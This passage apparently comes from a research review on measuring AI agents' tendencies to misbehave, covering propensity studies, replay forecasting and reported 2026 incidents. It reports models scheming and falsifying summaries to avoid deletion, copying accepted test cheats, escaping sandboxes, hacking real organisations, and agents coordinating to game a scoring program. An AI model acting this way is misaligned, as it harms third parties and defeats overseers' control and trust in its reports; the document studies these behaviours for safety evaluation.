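| Non-strategic | Reasoning instruction | How the model should think about the task | Smaller than for the other instructions |
| Non-strategic | Irrelevant content | How many unrelated emails or alerts there were | Up for Anthropic's models, down for Meta's |
| Non-strategic | Date | When the scenario took place | No consistent effect |
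| Non-strategic | Tag | The label on the space for reasoning | Very small |

UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, gives an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for both goal instructions and goal conflict. When either factor clearly affected a given model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Such a consistent pattern is very unlikely to come from a quirk of one prompt.

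Whether misbehavior would work had only a weak effect on whether models misbehaved, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that they misbehave in order to achieve something. In one variation, the user's calendar showed a meeting later that day with an email's intended recipient, so withholding the email would achieve nothing. A model that withheld the email to keep information from that person should have stopped withholding it in this variation.

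Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. But the clues about efficacy were often subtle, while the conflicts over goals filled several paragraphs. Nobody checked systematically whether the models had understood the clues.

To compare the two groups of factors, UK AISI measured how much each group improved the formula's fit, alone and when added to the other group, and averaged the two. For example, if the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100, the strategic share is 55%, the average of 60 and 50. For most models the share was between 30% and 70%. UK AISI acknowledges that the split is somewhat arbitrary, because other factors might have given a different one. Adding a few more dates and labels, or leaving out the instruction to consult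 people, might change the share without making a model any more or less strategic.

The institute's summary concludes that earlier examples of bad behaviour are "in part indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper is more cautious and says that the study provides no direct evidence about why the models misbehaved. The paper's position is easier to defend. A model that treats its situation as a story would also be more likely to misbehave after reading several paragraphs about a conflict, because the conflict makes betrayal a more natural next scene.

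### Behaviour that was hard to classify

More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, which would be worrying if it meant they were more likely to act against people who disagreed with them. Much of this result came from a single environment, in which a director asked an assistant to send an email objecting to the company's choice of computer chips. Not sending the email counted as unsanctioned behavior. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the director for confirmation first when there was one.

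Many managers would welcome that. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the chief financial officer had already approved the purchase and that reopening the decision might cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Järviniemi and colleagues had made the decision urgent and the director busy to try to ensure that a delay would be harmful, but they accept that the models may have meant well.

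The researchers repeated the analysis without the four environments where the behaviour was most open to a benign explanation. For the more capable half of the models, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly. The study's clearest finding about strategic behaviour is therefore weakest for the models most like current ones.

Another of the four environments probably measured capability as much as propensity. Models had to check transcripts of their own copies for cheating and recommend whether to continue deployment. Many recommended continuing because they had failed to read all the transcripts. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B took the "unsanctioned" action in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, which looks more like carelessness or confusion than a nearly universal wish to protect its copies.

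### What the formula leaves out

Some of these environments needed about a dozen changes or substantial rewriting before any misbehaviour appeared. Järviniemi and colleagues' precautions against circular analysis protected the comparisons between factors but didn't make the environments typical of real work. The researchers also increased the frequency of conditions they expected to cause misbehaviour, so 75% of runs with the relevant choice included a goal conflict.

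The overall rate of unsanctioned behaviour, 21%, depends heavily on the choice of environments, so it does not estimate how often models misbehave outside the study. GPT-5, for example, never misbehaved in 5,309 runs across 10 of the 11 environments, but did so in 30% of runs in the other one.

Some models also raised the possibility that they were in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues checked. A goal conflict increased the odds of such remarks by up to twofold. So a factor may change a model's behaviour partly by making the scenario look artificial, but the data weren't good enough to tell how much this mattered.

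The formula also fits only moderately well. For a few pairs of models and environments, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same combinations of factors 30 times each to separate predictable differences from the randomness in a model's answers. A version of the formula with extra details about each scenario explained about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12 factors alone often explained much less.

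One reason may be that factors don't act separately. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it is under threat and nobody is watching, and 2% of the time otherwise:

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is watching: true rate | 2% | 2% |
| Someone is watching: rate from the formula | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Nobody is watching: true rate | 2% | 20% |
| Nobody is watching: rate from the formula | 3.4% | 18.6% |

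If each condition had the same number of runs, the formula would wrongly imply that a threat makes a watched model nearly six times as likely to misbehave. Yet people worried about scheming want to detect exactly those models that misbehave only when they can get away with it.

Researchers can add terms for such combinations, but estimating them requires more data. In one exploratory analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was watching, or when the model had particular instructions for reasoning. They found nothing significant.

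### Instructions from real products

Researchers can avoid tuning a scenario to produce a behaviour if they accept that the behaviour may hardly occur. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) built four realistic settings in which an agent could scheme to preserve itself, acquire resources or protect its goals. They usually ran each condition 100 times. Even with the strongest incentives, nearly every model's rate of scheming was about zero.

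The exception was Gemini 3 Pro. In a task about cutting a budget, it recognised in three of 100 runs that deleting itself was the most cost-effective option, and falsified data in its summary for the user. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. Likewise, a model with no cases in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be too high to ignore in an agent that does millions of tasks.

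The agents almost never mentioned that they might be in a test, so suspicion probably doesn't explain all of their good behaviour. Hopman and colleagues still regard the rates as lower bounds, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

The researchers then added short passages encouraging initiative and persistence to the agents' instructions. Designers of earlier safety tests had written some of these passages to bring out bad behaviour. With these passages, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the budget task rose from 3% to 91%. The agents could still complete the task honestly, and nothing in the passages told them to deceive anyone.

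Others came from commercial products such as the coding assistants Cursor and Codex. Most of these left scheming near its original rate, but a passage from Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%. In its reasoning, the model cited the passage's wording to justify the deception. Ordinary instructions are therefore not always safe, but these results don't show that encouraging an agent to persist usually makes it scheme.

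Hopman and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro with the Comet passage to test other changes:

| Change | Rate of scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| The agent no longer faced deletion | 3% |
| Its analysis was only one input to the decision | 7% |
| It couldn't edit files | 7% |
| It had no tools at all | 63% |

Removing the threat of deletion reduced the odds of scheming by a factor of more than 40, far more than any average effect that Järviniemi and colleagues found. But this may be weaker evidence of self-preservation than it looks. Hopman and colleagues chose this combination because its rate was high, which again creates a risk of circular analysis. Taking away one tool also had almost the same effect, although the agent had just as much reason to avoid deletion. Lack of opportunity can't explain that drop, because the agent schemed most often when it had no tools.

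Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes increased scheming. Its reasoning suggested that the remark drew its attention to the chance to alter the spreadsheet first. Hopman and colleagues infer that associations in the prompt influence current models more than coherent strategy does. They also doubt that one number can describe a tendency to scheme. The two results for tools support that doubt, because a developer who tested only the version that couldn't edit files would badly underestimate the rate in the version that could.

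### A teammate's accepted cheat

Agents rarely encounter threats of deletion or passages that praise initiative, but they encounter code submitted by other agents whenever they share work. Vaid (2026) studied exposure to such code in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

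Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent could follow the rule without knowing how to solve the problem. It could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test.

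When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. With the same models and the same rule, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% did when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
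|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheats in view is much higher than the 7% rate for agents working alone. An experiment traced most of the gap to one sentence in the team instructions, the statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that received an empty record without it. The sentence contains no threat, goal or encouragement to cheat, and a tester could easily have left it out of a list of factors to vary.

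Models responded very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, since it had evidently found the fault.

Agents may have copied the cheat because its acceptance looked like permission, or because it showed them how to pass a test that every honest attempt failed. Vaid reports evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, so the agents were sensitive to approval. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown them still cheated.

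Warnings also greatly reduced cheating. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record didn't show acceptance.

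Vaid pooled ten comparisons and estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. In Järviniemi and colleagues' study, goal conflicts multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5. The gap suggests that testers who look only for rebellious motives could miss much larger influences on what agents do. However, the studies used different models and counted different acts, so the gap doesn't show that imitation always has a larger effect than conflict.

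The experiments have limits too. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The effect also varied with the problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Even so, a developer who tested Luna only on its own would have seen cheating in 7% of runs and could have released it into teams where nearly every agent cheated.

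### Estimating a position on a scale

These experiments all measure how circumstances change behaviour, but none gives a system a score that testers could use to predict its behaviour on a new task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to provide such a score with their band model, in which a system succeeds at a task if its position on a scale falls within the task's band.

In one example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a system that may prefer red to blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A system that gets the $101 question wrong and the $200 question right probably has a moderate preference for red, so its position lies between the upper limits of the two bands. The researchers use about 250 questions for each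 trait and look for the position that makes the system's whole pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

Multiplying two S-shaped curves to make a band gives too low a probability of success in the middle when the band is narrow. With a standard slope and a band one unit wide, a system in the middle would succeed only 39% of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fix this by making the edges steeper for narrow bands and rescaling the result, so that the probability of success is 1 in the middle and about 0.5 at the edges.

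The researchers tested 12 models with no instruction and with seven levels of instruction, from strongly biased one way to strongly biased the other. This is a kind of positive control, because they knew which bias they had tried to create. In most cases, the correlation between the level they asked for and the position they measured was at least 0.9. But for one small version of Qwen 3, it was only 0.41 for risk aversion and 0.30 for introversion. The correlation alone can't show whether the model didn't follow the instructions or the test didn't detect that it had.

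The method also scored models that were given no instructions. On a risk-aversion scale from −3 (reckless) to +3 (too cautious), Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, while two other models scored close to zero. Testers could use such differences to choose a model to handle someone's savings, if the scores carried over from multiple-choice questions to real decisions.

Romero and colleagues' battery tests 28 traits with questions set in risky fields such as financial advice and cybersecurity. They took the traits from human psychology and grouped them into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. In one question, an AI anaesthetist must decide whether to send a patient's heart rate to an AI surgeon who urgently needs it. Only a system with an extreme aversion to cooperation would refuse and let the patient die. Other questions about cooperation detect systems that cooperate too much.

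The list doesn't include honesty or willingness to accept human control. Someone would still have to write scales for the risks that most concern AI developers. Borrowing traits from psychology also assumes that categories made for people fit language models.

### Personality scores that come from the questionnaire

There is good reason to doubt that assumption. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk that psychologists designed for people. Personality questionnaires often include statements that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who tends to agree regardless of content will agree with both.

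On a scale from 1 to 5, suppose one respondent answers 4 to the first statement and 2 to the other, while another answers 4 to both. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait and the answering habit, which they call response bias, as follows:

trait = 3 + (first answer − second answer) / 2

response bias = (first answer + second answer) / 2 − 3

The first respondent has a trait score of 4 and no response bias. The second has a neutral trait score of 3 and a response bias of 1. If the questionnaire had contained only the statement about worrying, both would have looked equally anxious.

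Meyer and colleagues calculate the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias as (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation between respondents' average answers to the two types of statement. For anxiety and related feelings, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so response bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across five personality traits, the figures were 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every statement.

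Tests that involve choices instead of self-description had the same fault. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to seek risk. Across 29 instruments, models' answers seemed most consistent when all the questions were scored in the same direction, and the consistency almost vanished when half were scored in reverse. A test could therefore get a high reliability score even if it measured only a preference for one end of the scale.

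The bias was smaller in the ten commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude models, but it didn't disappear. Most of the others were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the 81% to 90% figure may be too high for the best current systems.

Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Their percentages describe differences between models on borrowed tests, and a model's tendencies may show up in tests that suit it better. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They asked 25 models to advise people facing realistic dilemmas and sampled each model's advice 20 times. Even on dilemmas that split human volunteers evenly, a model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on average.

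The models' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted the advice they gave. For example, models often agreed that people should think before acting, then recommended impulsive actions. So a model can have a stable tendency in a given situation that a questionnaire fails to detect.

The artefact affects experiments that vary the circumstances much less than it affects questionnaires. A model's habit of choosing option B can change its questionnaire score, but the habit stays the same when researchers add a threat or a teammate's cheating, so it can't easily explain why the model's behaviour changes. These experiments also count actions, such as hiding a message or submitting rigged code, instead of ratings.

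The band model is more exposed, since it relies on multiple-choice questions and compares models with one another. Its questions have right and wrong answers, which gives it some protection. In Romero and colleagues' battery, half of the questions for each trait test for too much of the trait and half for too little, so a model can't get an extreme score just by leaning the same way on every question. But nobody has yet applied Meyer and colleagues' test to the battery, and balanced questions don't guarantee that a trait from human psychology means anything for a machine.

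### How close this is to a response function

Voudouris and colleagues want testers to define and scale the circumstances in advance, measure the behaviour at many points, and use the resulting function to predict the behaviour in other circumstances. The experiments meet these requirements to varying degrees.

Most of the strategic factors in the 12-factor study were either present or absent. An odds ratio for such a factor shows the direction and size of its effect, but not how serious a conflict has to be before a model begins to misbehave. PropensityBench and Vaid's experiments use graded scales. The number of accepted cheats, from zero to three, can be counted without looking at the results, and the rates form a curve that is steep at first and then levels off. This curve is a rough response function for one kind of cheating, and its shape differs for each model.

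These experiments are weakest at predicting behavior in new environments. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate baseline for every pair of model and environment, so their formula can't give the rate in an environment they haven't tested. The relative importance of the factors also varied greatly between environments, even between the email about computer chips and the messages to the chief executive, which have similar themes and structures. Researchers could test how well the factors' effects generalize by fitting them on ten environments and predicting them in the eleventh. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did make predictions for unfamiliar tests, but these were about correct answers to harmless questions, and the improvement was small.

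These experiments therefore support modest predictions about similar cases. A developer can expect most models to show less unsanctioned behaviour when they are clearly instructed to consult people, and should expect agents like Luna to copy cheats that an automated check has accepted. A developer can't yet use the results from one scenario to calculate how often an agent will misbehave in a different job.

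That number also depends on how often each set of circumstances arises, so even a perfect response function wouldn't be enough to calculate it. Vaid shows that one accepted cheat can transform a team's behaviour, but doesn't establish how often a first cheat gets past the checks when companies use such teams. We can learn that only from records of agents doing real jobs.

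## Evidence from systems in use

A developer can test an agent by placing an opportunity to misbehave in its real work, without suggesting that the agent take it. Testers call this a honeypot. Because the surrounding work is real, the result should be closer to how the agent behaves in normal use than the result of a test set in a fictional company.

### Opportunities planted in real work

*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini models would pursue instrumental goals, such as staying in operation. The researchers planted opportunities to do so in coding tasks in Google's own alignment research codebases.

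The models didn't scheme unprompted in the setting where Google uses them internally. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt gave them a hidden goal, urged them to pursue goals, or encouraged them to be aware of their own situation. They seldom showed signs of suspecting a test, and when they did, it was usually because of the added prompt rather than the codebase.

Hopman and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added passages about initiative to agents' instructions. In both studies, a model's behavior under a provocative prompt did not reliably predict its behavior without one. But Google can take reassurance from this only about staff who don't write such prompts, because a team that tells its agent to be persistent and keep its goals in mind may create the conditions in which Gemini sometimes schemed.

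### Replaying real conversations

Honeypots cover only the opportunities that testers think of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to avoid this limit. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an old model, cut each one off just after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and counts the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the new model is released, they apply the same count to real conversations to check the forecast.

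In a sample of replies from real use, the share that shows a behaviour is an estimate of its rate in expected use. Evaluators don't have to list the circumstances of use or guess how common each one is, because the sample already contains them in roughly the right proportions.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and the coding agent Codex, so their main results concern ordinary chat.

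The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. However, the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release, so the task was slightly easier than a true forecast.

### Whether difficult prompts predict ordinary use

OpenAI's system cards also report how models respond to "Challenging Prompts", real users' prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Of everything in the study, these prompts are most like a red team's collection of successful attacks. Williams and colleagues checked whether a model's results on them predicted if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release.

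In the 13 cases where the real rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 7 times, about as often as a coin toss would. Replaying ordinary conversations got 12 right. A developer that used Challenging Prompts to decide whether its new model would produce less prohibited content would have been wrong in nearly half of these cases. With so few cases, the true accuracy of Challenging Prompts could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%, and the comparison covers only prohibited content, not deception or other misconduct by the model.

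Challenging Prompts predicted rates better after the researchers fitted a formula linking earlier models' scores to their real rates. Even then, replaying conversations gave the better estimate for six of the nine kinds of prohibited content.

### How wrong the forecasts were

The forecasts from replayed conversations had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this right will have a high correlation. A fairer test compares the method with assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. The method was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It did better mainly where rates changed a lot, in 8 of 11 such cases. These cases matter most to a developer, but nobody knows in advance which they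 will be.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the source of the forecast errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages were the same ones it had originally received, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay and the real product, such as how the tools worked. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

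Misbehaviour rates for a single model often varied more during its time in service than between models. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this, but a rate measured in one month can evidently be out of date in the next, even if the test copies real use perfectly.

Agents are harder to replay, because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex. At first, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

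Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking much less like tests than constructed scenarios do. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. However, this shows only that a separate detector can't distinguish replayed conversations from real ones.

The method provides little information about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The method also depends on private data, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get evidence from real usage. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

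An auditor can also miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) suggests having models look for it in users' responses. A user's complaint that the model lied, for example, points to possible misbehaviour, but this method can reveal only what users notice.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers and testers found that agents had attacked or interfered with real systems during tests that were not designed to bring out misconduct.

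The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board during a test of hacking skill, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of an inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research). Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have wanted mainly to understand how the scoring worked.

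In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

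Anthropic first blamed operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation, they judged that 79% of the pieces indicated a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of them.

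In August, UK AISI reported another case, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that the company considers much less severe, with minimal effects, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction on data that required payment. But some of them may be more informative about everyday work, because Anthropic examined its staff's own use of Claude as well as tests.

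The main complaint about the blackmail study, that researchers rewrote a prompt hundreds of times until a model misbehaved, does not apply to these incidents. They show that models can misbehave this way, and they had real victims. But the circumstances were far from ordinary. In the intrusions Anthropic and UK AISI reported, someone had told the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that would normally block this. Anthropic thinks the same conduct is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

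An incident also shows only one of the things a model might have done. In one of Anthropic's four cases, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from just before that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts. The original record alone would have made the model seem more careful than it was.

### Whether earlier tests gave warning

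Anthropic says that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

Earlier signs had been weaker. Anthropic's system cards had reported that Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials and that Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. The other, trained without those tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs and too small to act on. Employees found the second version more useful, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now regards dropping the practice tasks as a mistake.

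Claude models had been getting perfect scores on the blackmail test, but those scores did not predict the four incidents. The test measures whether a model acts to protect itself, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task in the incidents.

PropensityBench was closer to what happened in the incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The benchmark includes a permitted tool that never works, which had seemed unrealistic, but something similar arose there by accident. The model made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. Developers could use PropensityBench to learn about this kind of situation, but not to estimate how often their agents would encounter it.

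Observations of agents at work gave a more direct warning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious.

### Counting cases without a denominator

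A list of incidents shows that certain conduct occurs, but a rate also requires the number of occasions on which it could have occurred. The reported figures give very different rates depending on what one divides by:

| Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5, in UK AISI's test | 43 runs | 21% |
| 6 runs with intrusions, in Anthropic's first search | 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
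| 7 runs with intrusions, in Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million transcripts | 0.0000015% |

The 141,006 runs reported by TechSpot were hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. The 481 million transcripts include many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. UK AISI gave the model internet access in every run and counted a broader range of actions. All three rates may be correct, but none is the rate at which Claude attacks real systems. The 21% is also imprecise, because with only 43 runs, the true rate in that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

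The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a live connection, couldn't complete its task by permitted means, and had unclear instructions about what was off limits. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise when customers use its models.

The Hugging Face attack is closer to a single case than to 700 separate ones, because the agents influenced one another. Vaid's experiments show how quickly one accepted cheat can spread through a team. The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the message board, but that percentage is not a reliable rate for agents in general, since a second run of the same test might have produced no attackers or a thousand.

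The number of cases found also depends on how well someone searches. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts of the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. Misconduct that a model justifies in its reasoning may therefore be undercounted. A company that reports no incidents may have better models than Anthropic, or it may have searched less thoroughly.

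Monitoring everyday use can show how often a behavior occurs, but the rate depends on whether it is measured per output or per job. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one output, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single job. The notes don't give a rate per job, but if the true rate were 0.01% per completion and each output were independent, about 18% of jobs with 2,000 outputs would include a circumvention. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents were about that long. If the circumventions came in clusters, fewer jobs would be affected.

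### Taking a rate from one setting to another

After the incidents, Anthropic built two simulations that resembled them and tested eight of its models. In one, the model faced a capture-the-flag exercise that it couldn't solve within the rules. In the other, it had an ordinary technical task that it couldn't finish without leaving its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in.

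| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both simulations test whether a model will break a rule to finish an impossible task, but their results differ greatly. Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in a third of the hacking exercises and never tried to leave its sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often than Mythos 5 did, but was much less harmful in the hacking exercise. A developer who ran only one of these simulations and used it to predict the results of the other would have been badly wrong.

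Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. The model that ran the simulations was trying to bring out bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. The models did severe harm only when they had written that something about the situation was fake, which was correct because it was a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

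Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did in 38% of runs. The cheating-trained model served as a positive control, but its results don't show what OpenAI's agents would have done in the simulation.

Anthropic learned more about causes by restarting the real transcripts partway through and changing what the model saw. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. These are the results from that transcript:

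| What Anthropic added | Share of replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission, but hardly at all on whether the company was real. Reminding Mythos 5 of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

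These experiments estimate parts of a response function, and they start from real situations rather than scenarios tuned to produce a failure. But most of the replays began after the model had committed to a course of action, so they measure how readily it stops more than how likely it is to start. A developer could use the results to decide where to put reminders and prohibitions, but not to estimate how often the behavior would occur in other jobs.

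### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic holds that the models probably lack strong abilities to evade oversight, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from any remaining misalignment. Its evidence about misalignment comes from its experience with earlier models, its tests of the current ones and its experiments with deliberately corrupted training. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

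In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section's argument on behalf of METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but didn't, and they say Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

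Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring report, like a red team's failed campaign, is weak evidence of low risk if the same methods would probably have produced the same result even if the risk were higher.

In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into an outside organisation's systems during the January test, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The intrusion doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but weeks without a known incident are reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one.
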